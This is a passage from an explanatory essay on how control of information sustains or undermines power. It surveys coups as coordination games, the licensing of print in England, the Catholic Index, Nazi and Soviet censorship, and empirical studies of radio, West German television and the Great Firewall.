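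Courts reduce this problem by keeping judges out of cases in which they have an interest. A classification authority could similarly send every complaint about itself to a separate body, but this would do little if the same minister appointed the members of both.

### What people know about one another

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose Marta's hospital is one of twenty that have started closing their emergency wards at night. Most residents in every town are angry, but they would travel to a protest in the capital only if they expected thousands of others to come. If they hear about the other nineteen towns, they go. If an office removes every post about a closure as false, the residents of each town think only their ward closes at night, and they stay home. The office has prevented the protest without persuading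 anyone that the closures are a good idea or even that their own ward is open.

A single authority could hide public anger without deleting any posts, by ruling that bots wrote them. A resident would then see thousands of complaints and still not know how many of her neighbours were angry. Such rulings are useful when they are accurate, but people cannot easily check them and would be slow to notice a false one.

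The closest evidence on how such beliefs decide who holds power comes from military coups. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. His main case was Ghana, which had ten coups or attempted coups (Anderson, 2016).

Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. People often think of it as a battle that the stronger side wins, or an election that the more popular side wins. Soldiers find it hard to tell who is winning, and choosing the wrong side can be very dangerous. Among 100 officers, ten might be plotters while the other ninety would prefer the president to stay. If each of the ninety believes that the others are joining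 the coup, each has a reason to join too, and the coup can succeed against the wishes of nearly everyone who carries it out.

This explains why coup plotters so often seize the main radio station. They can then announce that the army supports them and that any resistance is minor. Every officer hears the announcement and knows that the others have heard it. It may be false at first, but it becomes true if enough officers act on it. Singh found a strong correlation between a coup's success and the plotters' ability to project control.

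That correlation does not prove that broadcasting causes success, because plotters strong enough to take a radio station may be strong enough to win without one. Other factors also matter besides control of the message. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, found that coups from 1950 to 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader.

The coup attempt in Turkey in July 2016 shows what can happen when plotters have not captured the leader and control only some of the channels. Soldiers took over the state broadcaster and made a newsreader announce that the army was in charge. President Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call on a journalist's phone and asked people to go out into the streets. Viewers now knew that the outcome was still open and that everyone else watching knew it too. The coup had failed by the next morning.

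A coup usually lasts hours or days, and its outcome depends mainly on people with guns. Singh did not study offices that would influence what millions of civilians believe about one another over many years. Applying his argument to such offices is an inference, and it is weakest where people can count one another without help, for example by seeing how many neighbours have come out into the square.

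### Do governments attack free expression first?

If control of information is so important for holding power, would-be autocrats have a reason to go after it early. Researchers who study democratic decline disagree about whether they do.

Rose Hadshar's *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026), a short, deliberately one-sided note, cites Boese and colleagues for the finding that free expression and the freedoms of civil society usually decline first. It also lists scholars who give a different order. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt say that leaders first capture the courts and the police, then hamper the opposition, then change the constitution and the electoral system. *State of the world 2021* reports that free expression worsened substantially in 35 countries between 2011 and 2021 and improved in only ten, but these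 totals do not show which freedoms a government attacked first.

*Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt, Boese and colleagues, 2022) tests the order in which institutions weaken, using all 69 completed periods between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. In 62 of these, the democracy broke down. The researchers expected the media and civil society to weaken first, but on average courts and parliaments did, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. A later version, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), covers 63 periods and reports the same order.

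The researchers disagree partly because they studied different countries. Hellmeier and colleagues compared the eight countries with the largest declines in democracy from 2010 to 2020 and found that governments repressed the media and civil society before they changed formal institutions. Sato and colleagues included the German occupations of the 1940s and sudden military coups, in which everything can collapse within a year. They also found that where democracy had lasted longer, leaders tended to attack the media, universities and civil society earlier, perhaps because the courts were harder to capture. Since 1994, however, the media and civil society have tended to weaken later in the process than before.

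Governments also attack different parts of free expression at different times. Of the 31 signs of decline that Sato and colleagues ranked, harassment of journalists and weaker parliamentary oversight of the government were among the earliest, while the range of political views in the press narrowed much later. But their method compares levels rather than changes. Each safeguard gets a score from 0 to 4, and if one scores higher than another most of the time, the method treats the lower one as having declined earlier. A safeguard that was always weak therefore appears to have declined early. The score for journalists' freedom from harassment averaged about 2.1, among the lowest of the 31, so its early place may partly reflect how badly governments treated journalists before the decline began.

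Courts and the press tend to weaken before elections do. A person who wants to overturn an official ruling may therefore still be able to vote against the government after she has lost the judge who could reverse the ruling and the newspaper that would have reported it.

### Three checkers and one minister

Capture means an institution comes to serve a single faction or the people it should check. Several checkers protect the public against both capture and honest mistakes, mainly when they do not share the same weakness.

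In an invented example, a country has one fact-checker with a 30% risk of capture, so the public has a 30% chance of being left without an honest checker. If there are three checkers, each with an independent 30% risk, that chance falls to 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

Now suppose one event, such as a new law that lets a minister appoint the heads of all three checkers, has a 20% chance of happening and would capture them all at once. If each checker's total risk of capture is still 30%, each must have a 12.5% risk of capture by some other route when the law does not pass, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The chance that the public has no honest checker is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%.

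| Checkers, each with a 30% risk of capture | Chance that none is honest |
|---|---|
| One | 30% |
| Two, with independent risks | 9% |
| Three, with independent risks | 2.7% |
| Three, with a 20% chance that one event captures all | about 20% |
| Ten, with a 20% chance that one event captures all | 20% |
| Three, with a 10% chance that one event captures all | about 11% |

The checkers' independence therefore matters more than their number. Adding seven checkers makes almost no difference while one law could let the minister capture all ten, but halving the chance of that law nearly halves the danger. Two checkers with separate risks protect people better than any number that share this risk.

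The 2.7% figure is the chance that no honest checker remains. People can still be misled when one does, because they have to work out which checker is honest. If they believe the majority, three independent checkers mislead them whenever at least two are captured. That happens about 22% of the time, only modestly less than the 30% for a single checker. An honest checker helps much more if it publishes evidence that people can examine for themselves, such as a photograph of the locked door, than if it only casts one vote out of three.

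In most countries, the government is the most likely shared risk. FES, a German political foundation, studied countries whose democracies were declining and found that over 80% of attacks came from the executive, the legislature or the bureaucracy. Roughly two-thirds of all attacks were on the media, civil society and civil liberties. A newspaper in a neighbouring country may know less about Marta's hospital than a local one, but her government cannot dismiss the foreign paper's editor.

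## What happened when one body licensed everything in print?

In the first centuries of printing, the publishers a government could not remove were usually printers in other countries. Two systems came closest to controlling everything in print at home. In England, a trade guild called the Stationers' Company worked with the Crown from 1557 to 1695 to stop books that no official had approved. In Catholic Europe, the Church kept an Index of Forbidden Books, which Rome first issued in 1559 and updated into the twentieth century.

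### The guild that policed its own trade

In 1557 Queen Mary I and her husband Philip granted a royal charter to the company of stationers, London's printers, bookbinders and booksellers. The charter barred almost everyone outside the company from printing in England, and let its officers search workshops and seize illegal books. Mary, a Catholic, wanted to suppress Protestant pamphlets, and the stationers wanted to keep out competitors. Her Protestant successor, Elizabeth I, also found the arrangement useful and confirmed the charter in 1559.

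An official, often a bishop's chaplain, normally read the manuscript of a new book and licensed it. The Stationers' Company then entered the title in its register, which gave one member the sole right to print that book, with no end date. The Crown needed few police of its own because stationers had a commercial reason to track down secret presses, which competed with them.

In 1662, two years after Charles II returned from exile, his Secretary of State told the House of Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped cause the civil war, much as Hobbes had argued about dangerous doctrines. The Licensing Act became law nine days later, according to *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008). Under the Act, senior judges licensed law books, the secretaries of state licensed history and politics, and the archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London licensed religion,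 philosophy and science. The Act left unclear who licensed the rest, so in 1663 the king gave most of it, including ballads and stories, to Roger L'Estrange, his Surveyor of the Press. The king or his ministers had chosen nearly all the licensers, though no single official judged everything.

A printer who broke the Act lost the right to work for three years, and for life if he did it again. Anyone who printed another stationer's book paid a fine, split equally between the owner and the Crown. The government prosecuted the worst cases as treason. In October 1663, L'Estrange raided John Twyn's workshop before dawn and found him printing a pamphlet in favour of armed revolt. Twyn refused to name the author, and the state executed him the following year.

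L'Estrange thought the stationers were the weak point in enforcement. A company officer who seized a popular illegal book might be taking it from a friend's shop, or losing a share of the profits. The government had already given the king's messengers a part in the searches, and L'Estrange spent much of his career quarrelling with the company. Others saw censorship as a business opportunity, including a group of printers who resented the booksellers' control of the company. In 1660 they had asked the king for a company of their own, claiming it was the only way to stop seditious books.

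### Locke's memorandum and the end of licensing

Parliament had given the Act an expiry date. It renewed the Act several times, let it lapse in 1679, revived it in 1685, and extended it twice for short periods in the 1690s. Each extension brought more complaints from constituents, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

In 1694 John Locke wrote a point-by-point memorandum on the Licensing Act. The Act banned books that were heretical, seditious, schismatic or offensive, and Locke objected that those in power could stretch such words to cover anything they disliked. He pointed out that people had once thought it heresy to say that anyone lived on the far side of the earth. He saw no reason why a man should not be free to print whatever he might say aloud, and answer in court for either if it broke the law. He compared gagging people in case they spoke sedition to chaining their hands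 in case they hit someone.

Locke was angriest at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". Its members held the sole right to print many Latin classics, and he complained that they printed them badly and charged scholars too much. He thought it absurd for anyone to own the works of writers who had lived before printing existed, and suggested that a publisher's right should end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the book's first printing. Instead of licensing, he wanted every book to carry the name of its printer or bookseller, who would be as liable as the author unless he could say where he had got the text.

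Locke's friend Edward Clarke led the case against the Act in the Commons. According to Deazley's *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* (2008), a committee recommended renewal in January 1695, but the Commons rejected the idea on 11 February without a formal vote. The Lords restored the Act, so the Commons sent them a list of reasons for letting it lapse. MPs mentioned the risk of a "great Oppression" by a new licenser, and argued that the Act had failed in its purpose and that the courts could already punish seditious writers. Most of their reasons concerned trade, including the stationers' abuse of their position and their hold on the classics. The Lords gave way on 18 April, and the Act expired in May.

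The historian J. P. Kenyon concluded that problems with the company's control of the trade persuaded the Commons, "rather than any abstract love of freedom". The list of reasons alone would not prove this, because MPs wrote it to win over the Lords and may have chosen arguments they thought would work. But on the same day that the Commons rejected the old Act, it asked Clarke and others to draft a new one, and their bill kept licensers for books on religion, law and affairs of state. Most MPs seem to have been willing to accept licensing if it covered less and did not come with the stationers' monopoly.

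The stationers had enforced licensing for more than a century, but they helped to block the bill, which would have kept it, because the bill did nothing to protect their exclusive rights. They told MPs that it would leave them "utterly ruined". The bishops backed them. Clarke and another friend, John Freke, wrote to Locke that the bishops did so "because they think property a very popular word, which Licensor is not". The bill never got out of committee. The letter suggests that dislike of licensers also had some influence, since even the bishops preferred to talk about property.

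Government control did not end in 1695. Within weeks the officials governing for the absent king declared that seditious libel, meaning writing that stirred up hostility to the state, was still a crime. Over the next ten years, politicians tried twelve more times to regulate the press by statute, but they passed only one law, which dealt with blasphemy. Meanwhile newspapers multiplied until sales reached 44,000 copies a week, according to a thesis by Kazan. In 1696 John Toland published *Christianity Not Mysterious*, which challenged Church doctrine. The Irish Parliament had the book burned the next year, but people had already read it.

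### Listing, expurgation and reading permits

Pope Leo X said in 1515 that Church officials should examine new works before they were printed. According to the University of Notre Dame's history of the Inquisition, other powers made their own lists. The University of Paris published the first formal index of forbidden books in 1544, and the University of Louvain followed in 1546 under the emperor's authority. Rome's first list, in 1559, condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion and were listed only because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers, booksellers and many scholars protested, and a papal commission issued a revised list with general rules in 1564. In 1571 the pope created a permanent office, the Congregation of the Index, which worked with the Roman Inquisition and the pope's chief theologian, according to The New York Review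 of Books.

The censors could forbid everything an author had written, forbid one title, or suspend a book until somebody corrected it. This correction, called expurgation, could be made in a new edition or by hand in existing copies, where owners and officials struck out passages and inked over the names of Protestant authors. Marcus's *Expurgated Books as an Archive of Practice* shows that the work required close reading, and that crossing out a line also draws attention to it. The censors also judged fiction and poetry. In 1573 editors in Florence published an approved version of Boccaccio's *Decameron*, a fourteenth-century collection of often bawdy tales, in which they turned sinful priests and nuns into laypeople but kept the sins.

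Some readers could get permission to read what the Index forbade. Physicians often applied, because Protestants had written some of the best medical books, and the Church usually granted a permit for named titles and a limited period. Under the 1564 rules, a bishop or inquisitor could also let a layman read the Bible in his own language. According to a review in Reading Religion, the pope's representative in Brussels preferred the 1564 Index to later ones because it left more of these judgements to local clergy. Permits helped the Church meet its need for good doctors, but they also made a scholar's access to books depend on staying on good terms with the officials who issued them.

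Penalties varied. In Venice, inspectors searched the customs house and the bookshops, fined dealers and burned the books they found. The Inquisition imprisoned some authors and had the philosopher Giordano Bruno burned at the stake in 1600, but many listed authors and their printers suffered no punishment. Publishers of approved books did well. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp produced more than forty editions of one official prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*.

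### What the lists did to printing

For a long time, historians judged the Index mainly by such cases. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert tried to measure its effect in *Freedom of the Press?* (2021). They matched a modern compilation of the sixteenth-century lists, which contains 2,118 authors, with a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. Listed authors accounted for 13.5% of the editions.

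Most authors are printed less over time, so a drop in editions after a ban would not prove that the ban worked. Becker and colleagues therefore compared the change for listed authors with the change for unlisted authors over the same decades, a method called difference-in-differences. They counted only authors with at least 25 editions and looked at cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued the list, from three decades before the list to three decades after. They also adjusted for lasting differences between authors and between cities. The table gives their main estimates of how likely a listed author was to be printed in a given city in a given decade, with changes in percentage points.

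| List | Before the list | Change, all cities | Change inside the issuing state | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | −1.5 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | −1.3 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | −1.4 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Rome, 1559 | 0.5% | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Munich, 1582 | 1.3% | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

The starting figures are low because most authors never appear in most cities. They are also averages for all the cities, so Venice's fall inside its own territory can be larger than 1.9. The Paris list cut printing of the authors it named by about two-thirds. Lists generally had more effect inside the state that issued them, though the estimates are imprecise and some of the differences may be due to chance. The Roman result is weak because Rome's list had no clear effect on the number of editions, and the authors it named were slightly more likely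 than others to get into print even before the list. Becker and colleagues found little or no change in Spain, probably because the Inquisition there had been stopping such books for decades before its first list.

The later lists had no measurable effect on Protestant authors, who had safe presses elsewhere, but the Rome and Parma lists reduced the printing of non-Protestant authors. The Church could still discourage critics within its own ranks, though it could no longer suppress its open enemies.

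These estimates could be too high for two reasons. Printers may have replaced banned authors with permitted ones, which would have enlarged the comparison group and widened the gap. Secret editions that left no surviving copy, or that carried a false place of printing, would also make printers look more obedient than they were. But Becker and colleagues treated every listed author as wholly banned, although the censors had condemned only some works by about a third of them. This probably understates the lists' effect.

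The study also found that cities that printed forbidden authors attracted more notable people. The data for this finding cover only the German-speaking lands, and tolerance might have drawn both banned books and talented residents to a city. The 2021 version also reported that these cities grew faster, but a February 2023 draft leaves that claim out.

### What the Index did to scholars

A ban can also change what people choose to write. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, studied nearly 3,000 published scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They measured each scholar's output by counting editions in modern library catalogues, including those published after the scholar's death. The median Italian scholar had 93 publications in 1470–1539 and 27 in 1680–1749. Across Europe as a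 whole, the median fell only from 53 to 51.

Italy also suffered wars, plague and a loss of trade in these years, so the decline alone does not show what censorship did. Blasutto and de la Croix built a mathematical model to separate the causes. It works like this:

1. Each generation of scholars takes its ideas from the books the last one left, and keeps the best.
2. Some books fit Church doctrine and others challenge it. Censors remove a share of the challenging ones.
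3. The next generation finds fewer good books of that kind to build on.
4. Safe work becomes the better choice, so talented people move into it and the following generation inherits fewer challenging books still.

In the model fitted to the data, removing 18% of challenging books was enough to reduce the share of authors who wrote them from 52% to 29% over about two centuries. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been an estimated 43% higher. The gap in actual publications would be larger, because a logarithm grows much more slowly than the number itself. About half of the loss came from talent moving to safe subjects, and the other half from books becoming unavailable. If Italian incomes had not fallen by about 20%, the same measure would have been only 12% higher.

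The 43% is only as reliable as the model, because nobody can observe an Italy without the Index. The model compares censorship with falling incomes, but does not test every other explanation for Italy's decline, such as the power of its guilds. The study is also not fully independent of the first one, since it used Becker and colleagues' estimates to check how imperfect enforcement would change the result. But it does identify a loss that a count of banned books would miss, because a scholar who drops a dangerous subject before writing anything never appears on a list.

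### Presses beyond the border

Rome claimed that its Index bound every Catholic without any ruler's consent. France and most of Germany did not accept it. Spain adopted the general rules of 1564, but its Inquisition never treated Rome's lists as binding and issued its own. When the Paris theologians banned a book, printers in Lyon, Montpellier and Holland took the business. In 1582 the bishop of Vienna, who could not read everything, allowed books printed in Munich, Ingolstadt or Cologne and forbade those from Wittenberg or Tübingen.

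The Index sometimes helped Protestants. Librarians in Oxford used it as a guide to the Protestant scholarship worth collecting, according to The New York Review of Books. The Venetian friar Paolo Sarpi wrote a hostile history of the Council of Trent, which had set the Church's answer to Protestantism. His book was published in London in 1619, in Italian and under a false name. McMahon and Marcus (2026) found in *Beyond Sarpi* that other prohibited books about the council worried Rome more. Smuggling did not always work. Two Antwerp printers who knew the Spanish market well could not get around the stricter controls of the late 1550s.

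Banned books escaped the Index through places whose rulers did not recognise it. This was less of a problem in England, where one law covered the whole country and the Act allowed printing in only a few places. English exiles printed books in Dutch cities and shipped them home, but L'Estrange complained mostly about London. In England, illegal books got through because of the people who ran the licensing system.

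Foreign presses could save a book but do little for its intended readers. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and forbade him to publish, he sent his last major work, on motion and the strength of materials, to a printer in Leiden, who published it in 1638. Physicists in Protestant countries could build on it openly, while Italians had to be more careful about the conclusions they drew from it.

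The Catholic Church added the last title to its Index of Forbidden Books in 1961 and gave up the list five years later. By then, too many new books were being published for a complete catalogue to be practical, as Catholic World Report's *When the Church condemned books* explains.

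## How far did propaganda ministries and state censors control belief?

Licensers and the Index could keep a book away from readers, but they had few ways to replace it. Twentieth-century governments had radio, film and a daily press, and could decide who worked in them. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built two of the most thorough systems. Nazi Germany controlled who could work in the arts and media, while the Soviet Union checked texts.

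### A licence to work in the arts

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and six weeks later he set up a Ministry of Public Enlightenment and Propaganda under Joseph Goebbels. In September Goebbels gained control of the Reich Chamber of Culture, which had separate chambers for literature, the press, radio, theatre, music, film and the visual arts. Anyone who made, sold or distributed cultural work had to belong to one of them. Officials could refuse or expel anyone they judged to lack "reliability and aptitude", and that person could no longer legally work in the field.

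Because the chambers could expel artists and bar them from working, they did not have to judge every picture and novel. In 1941 the visual arts chamber expelled the painter Emil Nolde, even though he was a member of the Nazi party, and barred him from working as an artist. The ban applied whatever he painted. The chambers used the same power to push out nearly all their Jewish members. For some years Jewish actors and musicians could still perform in a separate league, for Jewish audiences, with programmes that the ministry had approved.

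A German law of October 1933 made newspaper editors answerable to the state and barred Jews from the job. At daily press conferences in Berlin, officials told journalists which stories to run and how prominently. In 1936 Goebbels banned art criticism, so reviewers could describe an exhibition but not judge it. Unlike English printers in the past, most book publishers did not have to submit manuscripts in advance. But the literature chamber kept a confidential list of banned titles, and publishers who were unsure what was on it had good reason to avoid anything doubtful.

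Goebbels never had sole control over information. The party's ideologist Alfred Rosenberg, Hitler's press chief, the education ministry and, in wartime, the foreign ministry and the army all claimed a share of it. Hitler had the final say in their disputes but often left them unsettled.

### The Soviet censor's stamp

The Soviet government founded Glavlit, its main office for literary and publishing affairs, in 1922. A text passed through several hands on its way to the reader:

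1. The author left out whatever no editor would accept.
2. The editor, who could lose his job over a mistake, cut more.
3. A Glavlit censor checked the result against a secret manual of forbidden facts, which covered military sites but also such things as air crashes.
4. Party officials decided the difficult cases.
5. If the party line later changed, librarians moved the printed book to closed stacks, which readers needed permission to use.

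Soviet printers needed the censor's mark to print books and even small items such as posters. Glavlit's manual also restricted what anyone could publish about censorship. Soviet readers saw ordinary pages, without the inked-out lines that could make readers of expurgated Catholic books wonder what was underneath.

### Two writers and their characters

Glavlit could not censor manuscripts it never received. From 1959 the Moscow critic Andrei Sinyavsky published fiction in the West as Abram Tertz, and his friend Yuli Daniel later did the same as Nikolai Arzhak. The KGB, the Soviet security police, took until 1965 to identify and arrest them. Their trial opened in February 1966 on a charge of anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda, which required proof that they meant to weaken Soviet power. The prosecution looked for that intention in what their characters said and thought.

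In Daniel's story *This Is Moscow Speaking*, the radio announces a Public Murder Day, on which citizens may kill almost anyone. The hero briefly imagines attacking the country's leaders with grenades, remembers the killing he saw in the war, and recoils. Prosecutors treated the daydream as a call for terrorism. In a story by Sinyavsky, a failed writer rants about Chekhov, and the prosecution blamed Sinyavsky for the insults. He answered that words are not deeds and that an author is not his hero.

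The court could convict only by treating the stories as something other than fiction. An author who portrayed an enemy of the state convincingly would be treated as one, because a more persuasive speech by the character counted as stronger evidence against the author. The authors also could not refute the charge by showing that a statement was true, since nobody had claimed that it was.

The court sentenced Sinyavsky to seven years in a labour camp and Daniel to five. About sixty Moscow writers signed a letter asking for their release, and the journalist Alexander Ginzburg compiled a record of the case, which reached the West. He was later sent to a camp too. The state had decided how its courts would read the stories, but the trial also brought them to the attention of many people who would not otherwise have read or heard of them.

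### Radio before and after Hitler took power

In August 1933 Goebbels claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, without radio. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of broadcasting using two abrupt changes in what Germans heard. Until 1929 the stations broadcast mostly music, lectures and other non-political programmes. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, then added pro-government news and kept Nazis and Communists off the air. At the end of January 1933 the Nazis took over the stations.

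The researchers estimated the radio signal in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters and the shape of the land, then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with good and bad reception. They calculated that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, they would have won 41.0% instead of 43.9%. That 2.9 percentage point difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November.

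Goebbels was mostly wrong about how his party came to power. Its vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 while radio stations excluded it, and hostile news only slowed the rise. He had a better case for the weeks after Hitler became chancellor, though by then the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and breaking up their opponents' meetings. Comparing localities removes the effect of anything that happened equally everywhere, but it would not remove the effect of violence that grew worse near transmitters during those weeks.

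The Weimar government's ban on extremists on the radio seems to have worked while it lasted. But Hitler gained control of the stations when he became chancellor, and within a few weeks the Nazis were using them against their rivals.

Elections held under the dictatorship reveal little about opinion, so for later years Adena and colleagues counted deportations of Jews before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by other Germans, and antisemitic letters from readers to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Both were more common where people could hear Nazi radio. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers traced as far back as massacres of Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In places with a sizeable Jewish community and little history of antisemitism, better radio reception was associated with fewer deportations and letters.

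The researchers use this reversal to test whether the broadcasts persuaded listeners or merely informed them that they could attack Jews without punishment. If the broadcasts had only informed people, hostility should not have fallen anywhere, so at least some of the effect came from listeners changing their minds, in one direction or the other. The evidence is better for people who acted than for those who kept quiet, because most Germans neither wrote to *Der Stürmer* nor denounced a neighbour.

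### Western television in East Germany

Many scholars and officials believed that Western broadcasting weakened communist governments by showing people what their own media hid. East Germany was a good place to test this, because almost every household had a television set and most could receive West German channels. The exception was the area around Dresden, in the south-east, which was too far from the transmitters and lay behind hills.

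Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used a formerly secret survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. In the Dresden district 64% said they never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch, so the researchers compared districts and divided the difference in support for the regime by the difference in viewing. About two-thirds more of the respondents watched outside Dresden, so a gap of 0.1 points in average support between the districts would mean an effect of about 0.15 points on the people whose viewing depended on where they lived.

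Contrary to the usual belief, access to West German television raised support for the East German regime. The increase was 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, or 11% to 15% on average, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and parents' occupations. Viewers were also much more satisfied with how they could spend their free time. Kern and Hainmueller concluded that people watched mainly for entertainment, and that a few hours' escape each evening made life in East Germany easier to bear.

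They found supporting evidence in applications to leave the country, which could cost applicants their jobs. Within the Dresden district, counties with no Western reception had 6.03 applications a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.82 in counties with full or partial reception. The pattern was less consistent nationally. Dresden had the highest rate in 1988, but East Berlin, which had excellent reception, came second.

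The regime slowly learned the same lesson. After it built the Wall in 1961, party youth squads tore down aerials that pointed west, but they gave up because the campaign was unpopular. By the 1980s people were putting up illegal satellite dishes. When officials wanted to remove one in the town of Weissenberg, the mayor and local party members objected that residents had become more content and had withdrawn every application to leave the country. The mayor may have exaggerated to save the dish. In August 1988 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, allowed almost all private dishes.

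The study is limited because its survey covered only young people and measured only what they were willing to write on a form. The institute that ran the survey handed out unmarked questionnaires in groups and collected them in a sealed urn, which helped but may not have convinced everyone that their answers were anonymous. Fear would distort the comparison only if people in Dresden hid their views more, or less, than people elsewhere. Kern and Hainmueller found no sign of this when they compared Dresden with each of the other districts separately.

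### Free internet access for students in Beijing

The study with the strongest design is an experiment in China, where the government blocks many foreign websites through the Great Firewall. Chen and Yang (2018) randomly chose some of 1,800 university students in Beijing to receive a free tool for getting around the blocks. They followed the students for 18 months and recorded which foreign sites those with the tool visited. *The Impact of Media Censorship*, their paper on the experiment, is a draft of an article published the next year.

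SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that nearly half of the students given only a tool to bypass censorship never used it, and almost none of the rest spent any time on blocked news sites. Some students also received four months of encouragement, first through newsletters about foreign sites and then through news quizzes with small cash prizes. Their time on the Chinese edition of The New York Times rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, compared with the roughly 12.9 minutes a week American subscribers spend on the paper's website. The students kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of those newly exposed to foreign news later paid for access themselves.

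What they read changed their opinions. They knew more about events that Chinese media had censored, expected slower economic growth, and reported 21.3% less trust in the government than students without access. They were also more likely to plan to study abroad. Across all these measures together, the combination moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile, a modest shift. The students did not become more likely to protest.

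Knowledge also spread slowly. When one student read about a censored event, her roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang put this figure into a simple model and found that giving many more students the tool alone would still leave most of them uninformed. If every student also received the encouragement, the model predicted that the news would eventually reach all of them.

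Demand may have been low because people who grew up with a filtered internet did not know what they were missing. David Yang, who was raised in China, told the American Economic Association in *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that many Chinese people feel the domestic internet suits them well. That would make censorship partly self-sustaining, since people do not search for events they have never heard of.

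The students came from two elite universities, so their reactions may differ from those of farmers or factory workers. They may also have answered questions about politics cautiously, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, though the records of their browsing and their payments for access do not depend on their honesty. The government had no reason to react to an experiment of this size, but it might have shut down the tools if a hundred million people had started using them.

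### Opinions that people keep to themselves

All three studies have to deal with the possibility that people hide what they think under such a regime. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want because of the pressure they feel from others. In *Now Out of Never* (1991) and *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that it makes a regime look solid until shortly before it collapses.

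Kuran's model gives each person a threshold, the number of other people who must already be protesting before she will join. In a town of ten people, suppose one would protest alone, two need two others, and the rest need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten. One person protests and nobody follows. Now suppose the police insult one of the two who need two others, and she becomes willing to join after one. She becomes the second protester, which brings out the person who still needs two, and each new arrival brings out the next until nine of the ten are in the street. Only one person's willingness to protest changed, and a visitor who had asked everyone's opinion the day before would have noticed almost nothing.

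The East German survey shows how misleading public answers can be. Less than a year before the Wall fell, about 64% of the young respondents largely or fully agreed that they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, and 78% felt closely attached to East Germany. Some were surely lying, and others may have meant their answers at the time but cared little about them. Kuran cites a poll from early 1990 in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had totally surprised them.

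The leaders had no better view of public opinion. They never allowed the youth institute to survey the whole adult population, and officials had to approve its questions. The Stasi, the East German secret police, reported in June 1989 that the opposition had about 2,500 activists, with a hard core of about 60. That count may have been correct, but it could not include the hundreds of thousands who would join once others did. A regime that punishes honest answers loses information it needs to prevent a revolt.

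Nazi Germany had the same problem with bad news of any kind. The SS security service compiled secret reports on the public mood, and when these grew gloomy during the war, Goebbels complained that they were defeatist. In 1944 senior party leaders forbade their staff to help collect them. As fewer people dared to contradict the leadership, it had to rely more on its own propaganda.

### Censors, informers and soldiers

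Control of this kind also took an enormous number of people. Glavlit needed censors who could read everything from poetry to engineering journals, and editors who would do much of the cutting first. In 1961 the KGB confiscated Vasily Grossman's novel *Life and Fate*, along with his carbon paper and typewriter ribbons, but missed a copy he had left with a friend. The book came out in Switzerland in 1980. After the fall of Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's police chief, the publisher of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* sent subscribers pages about the Bering Sea and asked them to cut out the entry on Beria and paste these in, which left each owner to decide whether to do it.

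Informers made up for the shortage of officials. The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had far too few officers to watch the population and depended heavily on tips from neighbours and workmates. In 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million, together roughly one for every sixty people. Staff and informers were expensive, and they had friends, opinions and fears of their own.

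Enforcement also interferes with other things a government wants. Chen and Yang point out that China could do much more to disrupt the tools for bypassing its firewall, and does so for some cheaper ones during the annual session of its parliament. It presumably leaves them alone for the rest of the year because many businesses need them.

A state that needs people to carry out its orders gives each of them a chance to refuse. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where the authorities had assembled thousands of police and troops. The local commanders held back, and after that evening an order to shoot seemed much less likely. It is not yet known whether software could take over work that once depended on so many people's cooperation.

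### Changing minds and preventing protest

The studies give little support to the idea that a ministry can make a whole population believe what it likes. Propaganda moved opinion by a few percentage points in an election. It had a larger effect on people already inclined to agree and sometimes backfired among the rest. Restricting information also worked, mostly by leaving people uncurious. These results are averages over months or a few years, and nobody has been able to run a controlled test of the effects of a lifetime under one authority.

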